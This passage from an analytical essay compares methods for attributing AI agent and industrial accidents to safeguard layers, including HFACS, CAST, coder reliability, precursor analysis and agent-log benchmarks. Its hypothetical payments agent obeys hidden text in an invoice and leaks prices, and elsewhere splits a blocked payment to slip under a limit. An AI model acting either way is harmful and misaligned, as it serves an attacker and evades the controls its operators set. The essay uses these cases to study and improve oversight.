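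An HFACS analyst would probably classify the quick glance by the wholesaler's clerk as a skill-based error and the 300 payments in one afternoon as unsafe supervision. The administrator's decision to let the agent edit the supplier list could be an error or a supervisory failure, depending on the administrator's job. HFACS sorts human failures by their distance from the accident, and the same level can contain failures in release review, runtime controls and human oversight. A company therefore can't use HFACS to directly identify which safeguard layer failed.

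Shappell and Wiegmann didn't intend it to identify a single cause either. They warn that even naming a "primary" cause is full of problems. They cite estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents are due at least partly to human error, but they compare stopping at human error to telling patients that they are "sick" without looking for the illness.

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 versions of a program, goes further and rejects the search for a failed barrier. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Managers, engineers and software each set limits on the people or machines below them, and need feedback about whether those limits hold. Accidents occur when this control is inadequate, which can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

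CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the matching method of investigation. The analyst identifies the hazard and the limits that should have contained it, then maps who controlled what and the feedback they received. The analyst tries to explain why each controller's decisions seemed reasonable at the time and why they weren't enough. The analyst also looks for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.

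A CAST analysis of the €8,000 payment would focus on what people didn't know. The review team had approved an agent that couldn't edit the supplier list. The administrator then gave it that permission without telling the reviewers, and the clerk kept assuming the list would catch new accounts. A sensible repair would be to make any change of permissions trigger a new review and a warning to the clerks. This repair doesn't belong to any one of the three layers, so an analyst who has to code the incident under a single layer could easily miss it.

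The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the belief in a single cause "root cause seduction". This belief gives people an illusion of control, and they fix symptoms while the same accident keeps happening.

CAST results are hard for a regulator to combine. A hundred CAST reports would contain a hundred explanations and several hundred recommendations, but no common set of categories to count. CAST is therefore better suited to repairing one organisation than to ranking safeguards across an industry.

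### Hindsight and the choice of method

Investigators know how an accident ended, and Dekker observes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that they almost certainly know more about it than the people involved.

Suppose 600 of the wholesaler's suppliers change their bank details in a year, and the clerk also sees 30 forged changes. An investigator who knows that the €8,000 was stolen will see the new account number as an obvious warning, even though 95 per cent of the changes the clerk saw were harmless. The investigator may therefore code the clerk as careless for treating the forged change the way anyone would have treated the 600 real ones.

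Most investigations concentrate on the crew's actions, and Shappell and Wiegmann say this is why they find most of the causes there. *Hindsight Bias*, in *Behind Human Error*, reports that people typically attribute over 70 per cent of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error. This repeated finding has strengthened the belief that these industries have a human error problem, although the percentage partly reflects where investigators looked.

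*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight were based on the idea that accidents result from several conditions combining along a sequence, as in the Swiss cheese model. The causes that investigators found reflected their manual's assumptions, and these causes usually became the specific problems that organisations set out to fix. An article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists Leveson's STAMP among the ready-made models that shape accident analysis, often without anyone recognising it. An analyst using STAMP looks for missing feedback and so will tend to find it.

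The public record of AI incidents illustrates how much the available categories matter. The AI Incident Database includes automatically generated codes for 988 incidents, based on a list of AI risks from MIT. The codes list the AI system as the main cause in 699 cases (71 per cent) and a human in 281. The AI system's share is close to the share of accidents that other industries attribute to people, perhaps because in both cases the cause was coded as whoever or whatever acted last before the harm.

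Another code marks 958 of the incidents as happening after deployment. This doesn't show that runtime controls fail far more often than release review, because a weakness that reviewers miss usually does its damage after release. Any number of these incidents could therefore involve a failed review. None of the MIT codes records which safeguard failed.

### How often coders agree

If two analysts read the same report and name different safeguards, their totals depend on who did the coding. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

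kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each put 90 per cent of incidents in one category and 10 per cent in another. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

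The largest test of HFACS had 125 coders, each of whom classified 95 causes taken from real accident reports. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the coders were safety professionals who had just completed a two-day training course, and that they repeated the task two weeks later. Ergai's 2013 dissertation, which has the same title, gives the detailed results. In the second session, with 59 coders, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for the four levels and 0.66 for the 19 categories. Alpha is a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for many coders. By the standard Ergai used, 0.80 is reliable and anything below 0.67 is not.

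Some causes were easier to classify than others. In the first session, 99 per cent of coders put one cause in the category for communication and planning, while the most popular category for another received 22 per cent. Ergai found that agreement fell short in five categories, both between different coders and between each coder's two attempts. Three of the five concerned supervision. Coders usually agreed that supervision was to blame, but often disagreed about what the supervisors had done wrong. Reason considered such failures by managers better targets for repair than slips by the people they manage.

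Ergai's coders also had an easier task than real investigators because someone else had already picked the causes out of the reports. An investigator has to decide which facts were causes before classifying them, and two investigators may choose different ones.

Whether HFACS is reliable enough for official use is disputed. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that eight of the papers hadn't specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six found HFACS unreliable. The review had listed three of those five as finding it reliable. Those three concerned a military version with about 150 detailed codes, and their high overall agreement came mostly from coders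 rejecting codes that clearly didn't apply.

Suppose two coders each choose five of 147 codes to explain an accident, and they share only one choice. They agree on that code and on the 138 that neither chose, so their agreement is 95 per cent, even though their explanations are almost entirely different.

Shappell replied that the detailed codes are additions to HFACS rather than part of it, and that the review had tried to separate the two. Shappell attributed low agreement in some studies to poor training, too few accidents, and asking coders to identify causes before classifying them. Shappell co-invented HFACS and so has an interest in the outcome, but the point about detail fits Ergai's results, in which the four broad levels were coded more reliably than the 19 categories. Burnham's objection matters more to someone who wants to know exactly what to repair, because that requires the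 detail. The US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because it considered the military version of HFACS unreliable.

Trained specialists in other fields agree reasonably well. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues report that three analysts who applied HFACS to observations of heart surgery reached kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 at two hospital systems. But a high kappa may apply only to the easiest part of the work. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers classified the type of incident with a kappa of 0.95. A single researcher analysed each report for contributing factors and discussed unclear cases at weekly meetings, so the 0.95 doesn't measure agreement on why the incidents happened.

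### The CASE study of 62 agent failures

In August 2026, Telukunta and colleagues applied a written coding rule to failures of AI agents as part of their CASE framework. They screened 363 candidates and kept 62 failures. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' accident reports and researchers' disclosures, and one from another source.

Their layers are scales of organisation, so they don't match the three safeguard layers exactly. A failure belongs to the individual agent if a well-designed agent with suitable limits would have prevented it, and to groups of agents if it required several agents to interact. It belongs to human supervision if people had a chance to intervene but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority. It belongs to fleet operations if the problem was in something like deployment or missing monitoring. When several layers contributed, the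 earliest one that could have stopped the failure gets the primary code, and the others get secondary codes.

| Layer | Failures with this primary code | Share | Share of failures involving this layer at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | 52 | 84% | 85% |
| Groups of agents | 7 | 11% | 27% |
| Human supervision | 2 | 3% | 69% |
| Fleet operations | 1 | 2% | 79% |

A company guided by the primary codes would spend nearly everything on the individual agent and almost nothing on supervision or operations. If it counted every layer involved in each failure, supervision and operations would look nearly as important as the agent. Assigning each failure to the last layer involved would put 49 of the 62 failures (79 per cent) in fleet operations, compared with 2 per cent under the published rule.

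Telukunta and colleagues had expected groups of agents and human supervision to receive many more primary codes. They explain that their rule skews the coding towards the individual agent "by construction". For example, if a supervisor overlooks a dangerous action that tighter permissions would also have blocked, the rule assigns the failure to the agent. They argue that the secondary codes are better evidence, and these show that most failures involve several layers. They offer their results "as validation of structure, not precise measurement of magnitude".

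This is a fair defence of the primary codes, but the secondary codes are weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the features of each case, and fixed rules turned those features into layers. Results from two differently worded prompts to the model agreed with a kappa of 0.83. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that this measures the procedure's robustness, not agreement between independent coders, so they also gave one of the prompts to GPT-5.6, a model from another company. The kappa between the two models was lower, at 0.643.

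Both kappas cover all 363 candidates, most of which the study excluded, so they largely measure agreement about which cases to include. The two models disagreed mostly about whether a system acted autonomously enough to count as an agent. Resolving these disagreements increased the collection from 50 failures to 62 and changed only one primary code. Telukunta and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers are fairly clear.

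The two AI models agreed far less on secondary codes. On average, both models assigned only about 17 per cent of the secondary layers that either one assigned to a failure. The first author then settled the differences. Fleet operations is only a secondary code in 48 of the 49 failures that involve it, and human supervision is only a secondary code in 41 of 43. The claim that several layers usually fail together therefore depends on secondary codes, on which the two models seldom agreed.

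### Five incidents under three rules

To see the effect of a coding rule, suppose the payments company has five incidents and its investigators agree on which of the three safeguard layers could have stopped each one.

1. A fraudster sends a forged change of bank details, and the agent updates the supplier list and pays. Testing with forged changes, a locked list or a telephone call by a clerk would each have prevented the loss.
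2. A supplier sends the same invoice twice, and the agent pays both copies. Reviewers never tested duplicates, the software doesn't check for them, and a clerk overlooks two identical lines in the day's payments.
3. Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent email confidential prices to a stranger. A test with hidden text or a block on unknown addresses would have prevented this, but clerks don't see the agent's emails.
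4. The agent misreads a smudged invoice for €900 and pays €90,000. The error is too rare for any practical test to reveal, and the money leaves before a clerk can look. The payment limit would have stopped it, but someone had switched the limit off.
5. An approved supplier bills for goods that nobody ordered. The reviewers knew that the agent couldn't check orders and left this to the clerks, who didn't do it. The invoice breaks no rule that the software could enforce.

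| Incident | Layers that could have stopped it | Earliest layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged bank details | Release review, runtime controls, human oversight | Release review | Human oversight |
| 2. Duplicate invoice | Release review, runtime controls, human oversight | Release review | Human oversight |
| 3. Hidden text | Release review, runtime controls | Release review | Runtime controls |
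| 4. Misread amount | Runtime controls | Runtime controls | Runtime controls |
| 5. Goods nobody ordered | Human oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |

Each rule puts a different safeguard first.

| Coding rule | Release review | Runtime controls | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Last layer | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Any involvement | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The investigators agree on every fact, so better training or a higher kappa wouldn't remove the difference. The rules give the same result only for the last two incidents, each of which only one layer could have stopped. The ranking depends more on the rule when layers overlap more often.

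The any-involvement rule is the most useful of the three for a company that can afford only one repair. If the investigators are right, repairing runtime controls would have prevented four of these incidents, and repairing either of the other two layers would have prevented three. These counts add up to ten for five incidents, so they can't be read as shares of blame. The earliest-layer rule suits a company that wants to know how many of its problems it could have stopped before they reached later safeguards. The last-layer rule shows where the final chance to stop an incident was lost, but companies that use it will tend to blame clerks for accidents that began long before the clerks saw the payment.

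Coding any involvement also has a practical weakness, because the analyst often depends on what the original investigators recorded. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* (2026), a study of Korean accident reports, coded a factor as present if the report explicitly identified it as a cause or contributing element, and as absent otherwise. This makes the coding more consistent, but if the investigators never looked into staffing, it will be coded as absent even if it contributed.

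### What could have stopped 1,213 harmful systems

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a much larger study, examines whether anything stopped harmful AI systems and, if not, what was missing. Perez, a law professor, fixed the questions in advance and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. Perez then resolved the models' disagreements by a written procedure.

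After removing 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 left. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. The 972 therefore include a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. In the other 241 cases, automatic cut-offs stopped the system in only 32, companies withdrew their own products in 76, and public authorities, courts and infrastructure providers intervened in the rest.

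The coders judged whether a stop had been feasible in the 972 cases without one. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle but lacked something necessary, which Perez classed as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. The mall robot is an example of missing technology, because it couldn't detect the hazard in time.

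Perez concludes that stopping harmful AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem, but the 80 per cent legal share (506 of 632) depends heavily on the convention of coding harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Perez argues that what is mainly missing is a duty to remove such content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. But according to the coding instructions, reliably screening this content before publication isn't technically feasible either, so another analyst could reasonably have classed the same cases as technical.

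Claude cited the convention in its reasons for 331 of the 506 legal gaps, Codex for 322, and both for 249. If those 249 cases counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases in which the convention settled a disagreement between the models. This lowers the legal share to 77 or 68 per cent, depending on how the check treats those cases.

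The models agreed on 91 per cent of decisions about whether to include a case (kappa 0.47), 80 per cent about what stopped the system (0.46), and 60 per cent about whether a stop was feasible (0.32). Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do for the first two decisions. This explains less of the low kappa for feasibility, where the cases are spread more evenly. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

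Perez's procedure also resolved most close calls against the article's argument, and resolving them the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80 to 86 per cent. The legal share is 83 per cent among cases in which both models independently found a necessary element missing. These checks make the 80 per cent figure fairly convincing, but they support the legal share less, because both models were following the same instruction about deepfakes and could be expected to agree. Perez re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

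The legal share also reverses for some kinds of harm and system.

| Cases with a missing element | Legal | Technical | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

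The overall figure therefore mainly reflects content and simple tools, because only 35 of the 632 cases involved agentic systems. A regulator of AI agents who relied on it would look for missing legal powers when the more common gap was technical. Perez reports this reversal but calls it exploratory, because it wasn't among the predictions registered in advance. The classification of each system's autonomy is also among the least reliable in the study.

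Perez's result for agentic systems (86 per cent technical) gives little support to the CASE study's finding that 84 per cent of failures belong to the individual agent, because the two studies cover mostly different kinds of systems. Of Perez's 30 technical gaps in agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, both of which Telukunta and colleagues excluded. Only six involved software agents.

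### Why failures alone give no effect size

Even if every coder agreed and everyone accepted the coding rule, the codes wouldn't show how much difference a safeguard makes. Measuring that requires a comparison with cases that didn't go wrong, as with the missing access controls in IBM's survey. Human supervision played a part in 69 per cent of the 62 failures in the CASE study, but those failures don't show how often supervision was just as weak over comparable agents that didn't fail.

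Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 publicly described deployments. They found no evidence in any of them of measures to control interactions between agents, so the scores can't be used to compare the risk with and without such measures. Twenty-eight deployments had identical scores for all four layers. A measure counted as absent if public documents didn't mention it, so some companies may have had measures they didn't describe. The advice to build these measures first rests on the finding that interactions played a part in 27 per cent of failures while hardly any tools address them. This is a reason to try the measures, but it doesn't show how many failures they would prevent.

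Perez's 80 per cent has a similar limit. It is the share of recorded incidents in which nothing stopped the system, not the chance that a dangerous system will go unstopped. Perez acknowledges that a system stopped before it hurts anyone seldom makes the news. If people or software had stopped another 10,000 dangerous systems without this being reported, counting those cases would lower the share to under 9 per cent.

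Both studies have published or documented their codes case by case, so other researchers can recount the incidents under different rules. To estimate an effect, researchers would also need to code a sample of similar systems that had no incident. The coders should see only what was known beforehand and shouldn't know which systems later failed. Otherwise hindsight could lead them to judge the same clerk, with the same 300 payments to read, more harshly when the system later failed.

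## Counting what each layer stops and misses

A company that records both what each layer stops and what it misses can compare failures with successes. Suppose the payments company traces every dangerous situation its agents encounter over two consecutive quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Got past release review | 200 | 200 |
| Got past runtime controls | 20 | 40 |
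| Became incidents | 10 | 20 |

Dividing each number by the one above it gives a layer's miss probability. In both quarters, release review missed 20 per cent and human oversight missed 50 per cent, but the runtime controls' miss rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The incident rate alone could not have shown that the runtime controls were the layer that got worse.

The layer counts are also better evidence that something changed. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 10 and 20 incidents about one time in ten, but a gap as large as the one between 20 and 40 misses out of 200 less than one time in a hundred.

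The evidence is weaker for later layers because fewer dangerous situations reach them. In the first quarter the clerks saw 20 dangerous payments and missed 10, which is consistent with a true miss probability from 30 to 70 per cent. The clerks could have become much better or worse in the second quarter without the company being able to tell.

### Misses that nobody notices

The company has a record of every payment it blocks, but a bad payment that gets past every layer looks like a good one until somebody complains. Suppose the company noticed all 10 incidents in the first quarter but only 10 of the 20 in the second, because the other suppliers didn't report being overpaid. For the second quarter, it would know of 30 dangerous payments that got past the runtime controls, 20 of which the clerks caught. The clerks' miss rate would seem to have fallen from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, when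 in fact they still missed half.

The company can see an earlier layer's misses whenever a later layer catches them. It can see the last layer's misses only through the harm they cause, if at all. A company that got rid of its clerks would therefore also lose its main way of counting what the software lets through.

False alarms distort the counts too. The runtime controls blocked 160 payments in the second quarter, and the table counts all of them as dangerous. If 60 were harmless, the controls missed 40 of 140 dangerous payments, or 29 per cent instead of 20. Release review is even harder to measure, because an agent that correctly ignores a forged invoice may leave no sign that anything dangerous arrived.

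### Planted test cases

One remedy is to plant dangerous cases among the real ones. The company knows the right answer for each planted case, so it can count every miss, including those that would have caused no visible harm. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures.

Suppose the company plants 500 fraudulent payments and the runtime controls miss 60, or 12 per cent. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500), about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 9 to 15 per cent. If the specification allows a miss rate of 10 per cent, the company can't tell from this test whether the controls exceed it. With 240 misses in 2,000 cases, the interval would be about 10.6 to 13.4 per cent, and the company could conclude that the controls miss more than the specification allows.

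The interval accounts only for chance, but planted cases may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. They are easier if staff copy old frauds that the software already blocks, or if clerks learn to recognise the fake suppliers. Clerks may also read more carefully when they see a planted fraud every day than when they see a real one once a month. Planted cases are harder if the testers know the payment limit and the supplier list rules, and design their frauds to get around them.

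The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of crude and subtle frauds. Suppose the controls miss 2 per cent of crude frauds and 60 per cent of subtle ones. If nine in ten real frauds are crude, the controls miss about 8 per cent overall. On a planted set split evenly between the two kinds, they would miss 31 per cent. The company could correct for this if it knew the real mix, but it is least likely to have noticed the subtle frauds.

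Where the company plants the cases also matters. If it sends 500 forged emails to an agent that detects 80 per cent of them, and the software then misses 12 per cent of the rest, only 12 reach the clerks. To test the clerks properly, the company needs to plant payments directly in their list. Those payments should resemble the ones the software misses if the aim is to measure how well the clerks do now, and the ones the software blocks if the aim is to learn how they would cope without it.

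Repeating a similar test every quarter can reveal a change even if the absolute estimates are wrong, as long as nobody has learned to spot the test.

### Texas City and the four tiers

The oil industry learned from a deadly explosion that a company can count the wrong failures. On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid while workers were restarting a unit. Relief valves released the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and the liquid shot out of the stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), a digest from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

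BP then set up an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, and Douglas Wiegmann, who helped develop HFACS. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The panel found that this created "a false sense of confidence".

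The injury rates may have been accurate, but they mostly reflected safeguards such as handrails and careful driving, which don't stop a tower from overfilling. The payments company would make a similar mistake if it treated a drop in mistyped invoice numbers as evidence that its agents could resist fraud. The panel reviewed BP's oversight of its five American refineries and was not asked to establish what caused the explosion, so its finding doesn't show that better indicators would have prevented the explosion.

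The CSB recommended new indicators, and in 2010 the industry published a standard for them, API RP 754. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes the standard's four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Rough equivalent at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with more serious consequences | Large losses |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | Small losses |
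| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of Tier 1 or 2 | Frauds that the clerks caught |
| 4 | How well staff keep up safety routines, such as inspections and training | Share of permission reviews done on time |

Tier 3 comes closest to counting what each layer stops. It includes each time a process exceeds its safe limits or a safety system has to act. But to tell whether a rise in Tier 3 events means earlier barriers have weakened, a refinery also needs to know how many dangerous situations reached those barriers.

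Outsiders see even less. The standard defines Tiers 1 and 2 precisely enough to compare companies, which report them publicly as a rate per 200,000 hours worked. Each company chooses its own Tier 3 and 4 indicators to suit its equipment, and the CSB describes these as intended for internal use. That arrangement suits a plant manager who wants to repair a particular barrier, but it leaves a regulator mostly with totals.

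### Accident sequence precursors

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, looks for weak safeguards by examining partial failures and calculating how close each came to core damage. It can't find them by counting core damage accidents, because no American power reactor has had one since Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that the programme grew out of a 1978 expert review and the inquiry into Three Mile Island, both of which called for more use of operating experience.

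For an event such as a power cut, the NRC estimates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. An event generally counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) works through a storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Both emergency diesel generators worked. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of them, but operators bypassed it, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. The calculation had four main steps:

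1. The analysts set the probability of losing outside power in a storm to 1, because it had happened, and the probability of every other type of initial event to zero.
2. They marked as failed whatever had failed or been unavailable, including the clogged strainer, a fire pump under maintenance, and any return of outside power within 12 hours.
3. They generally kept the usual failure probabilities for equipment that had worked. The diesel generators ran throughout the storm, for example, but might not have.
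4. They added up the probabilities of all the sequences of further failures that would have ended in core damage.

The result was about 1 in 1,250, with a plausible range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The most likely route to core damage made up 35 per cent of the total. On this route, both generators fail, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

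The calculation can also estimate the value of a layer that nobody used. The plant had portable pumps and generators for long power cuts, but staff decided not to move them into place after the storm. Without this equipment, the chance of core damage would have been about ten times as high.

That estimate depends on the failure rates the analysts assumed. They had no suitable reliability figures for portable equipment, so they assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Assuming it would fail ten times as often would have raised the final result by 57 per cent, and using human error rates five times as high as those they assumed for operating the equipment would have raised the result by 135 per cent.

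The payments company could use a simpler version. When the clerks catch a fraud that the runtime controls missed, the analyst sets the controls' failure probability to 1 and keeps the clerks' usual miss probability of 50 per cent. Ten such catches of €8,000 each then count as an expected loss of €40,000, although the company lost nothing. The analyst has to estimate the clerks' miss probability from other data, such as planted payments.

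Near misses can differ greatly in importance. American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC selected 24 events from them for analysis, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC identified ten precursors that year, one of which had no event report. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two, including the storm at Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

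Counting precursors separately for each type of equipment can reveal patterns that don't show in the total. The overall rate of precursors showed no trend over the decade, but the 16 involving emergency diesel generators in the last three years tied for the most in the programme's history. This is a reason to look more closely at the generators, but it doesn't prove they are getting worse, because the NRC found no statistically significant trend in their failures over the whole decade.

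Even this programme has gaps. The NRC notes that plants don't usually file an event report when only one of several redundant sets of equipment fails. Analysts can find some of these failures in inspection reports, but a failure is still easier to overlook when the backup equipment works.

### Finding the failed step in agent logs

AI agents record much of what they do, which should make counting easier. But a single task can take dozens of steps, and an early mistake may cause no visible trouble until the end. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI models can find the mistake in a failed task's log.

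The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems. A method has to name the decisive error and the agent responsible for it. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier, because a method can pick the right agent at the wrong step.

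*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. The method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map, and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly attributed the error to the second agent's reading of the table rather than to the search or the final answer.

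Deng and colleagues also reran the 2025 methods with current models on Who&When and on 300 text runs from its successor, Who&When Pro. The table gives each method's best result with any of three models.

| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: exact step | Pro: right agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (2025) | 62.5% | 17.9% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| Binary search through the log (2025) | 64.1% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
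| DeFA (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Planted errors probably explain much of the large gap between the two benchmarks. Who&When contains failures that arose naturally. For Who&When Pro, researchers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the right answer much more certain, but planted errors may also stand out. Some of the test data revealed where the errors were, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove it before testing its method. The benchmarks also cover different tasks and systems, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much easier planted errors are to find.

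A method can find the step where an error occurred without identifying the type of error. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the type correctly in at most 41 per cent of runs. A company needs to know both the step and the type to decide what to repair.

Incomplete logs make the task harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received and produced. One method found the exact step in 30 per cent of them, but in only 17 per cent when given only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system's documentation. Letting a method rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33 per cent. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases.

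The benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved at that point. Under the definition Deng and colleagues use, the blame would normally fall on the agent that invented the fact.

An imperfect tool could still produce useful totals, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose the decisive failure was in release review in 20 incidents, runtime controls in 60 and human oversight in 20. A tool that is right 70 per cent of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two layers would report 26, 48 and 26, which keeps runtime controls first. A tool that is right 76 per cent of the time but blames human oversight whenever it is wrong would report 14, 42 and 44, pointing the company to the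 wrong layer even though it is more accurate.

All three benchmarks consist of failed runs, and most of the mistakes they locate were made by agents rather than safeguards. To calculate miss probabilities, the company would also have to search successful runs for dangerous steps that a safeguard stopped or that happened to do no harm.

### One payment in several logs

The company also has to recognise the same dangerous situation in each layer's records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that evidence about a single decision by a group of agents is scattered across each agent's context, the logs of the tools they used and the messages they exchanged, and no shared identifier connects them. When several vendors run parts of a system, each may hold only part of the record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that people routinely copy agents' outputs into emails and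 reports, which strips out information about how the agents produced them. Its experiments suggest that when ordinary logs are missing, investigators can still recover some of what happened and who was responsible.

Counts can be badly distorted when related log entries aren't linked. Suppose an agent tries to pay a fraudster €12,000, the software blocks the payment because it exceeds the €10,000 limit, and the agent then sends two payments of €6,000. The controls failed to stop one dangerous situation, but the log contains one block and two approvals, so counting the entries separately makes it look as if the controls missed two of three dangerous payments.

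To avoid this, the company could give each invoice a number that it keeps through every retry and layer. The invoice's record would include the version of the agent that reviewers approved, the software's decision and the rule behind it, the clerk's decision, and whatever the company later learned about the payment. The company could then fill in most of the table at the start of this section by counting invoices.

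More logging doesn't necessarily make records more useful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a complete record can still be unintelligible to the people affected, or never reach anyone with the power to order a remedy. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that protecting a record from tampering doesn't make it true. A digitally signed entry can help show that a clerk's account approved a payment at 3.52 and that nobody changed the entry afterwards, but not that the clerk read the invoice. The company would learn more about whether the clerk reads invoices by planting a few forged ones and checking whether they are approved.

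## Changing one safeguard at a time

A company that can't follow each payment through its layers can still learn about one layer from its incident total. It has to change only that layer and compare the new total with what the total would have been without the change, which it can only estimate.

### Switching a safeguard on at random

The payments company is considering having its clerks phone every supplier whose bank details have changed. For a year, a computer randomly assigns each of the company's 10 million payments to one of two groups, and the clerks make the calls for only one group. The 5 million payments in the group without calls lead to 50 incidents, and the 5 million in the group with calls lead to 25.

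Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of frauds, and the same agent and software handle both. Everything except the clerks' miss probability therefore cancels out:

rate with calls ÷ rate without calls = (m3 with calls) ÷ (m3 without calls) = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

The calls appear to halve the clerks' misses, although with so few incidents the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 69 per cent. The payments that get calls are chosen at random, so the result avoids the confounding that affects surveys. It shows how well the repair works, but not why incidents doubled the year before.

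Assigning individual payments works only if the treatment of one payment doesn't affect the next. A clerk who has just caught a forged account by phone will probably be more suspicious of the payments that follow, including those in the group without calls, which would make the calls look less useful than they are. The company could assign whole offices instead, but with only a few dozen offices, the most heavily attacked ones could easily end up in the same group by chance.

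Release review is even harder to test this way because it acts on whole agents. The company could review a random half of its new agents under stricter rules, but if it releases six agents a year, one unusually bad agent could decide the result.

### Testing two changes together

The company might also want to lock the approved supplier list so agents can't edit it. It can test both changes at once by dividing its payments into four groups, in a two-by-two factorial design. The table shows incidents per million payments.

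| | No calls | Calls |
|---|---|---|
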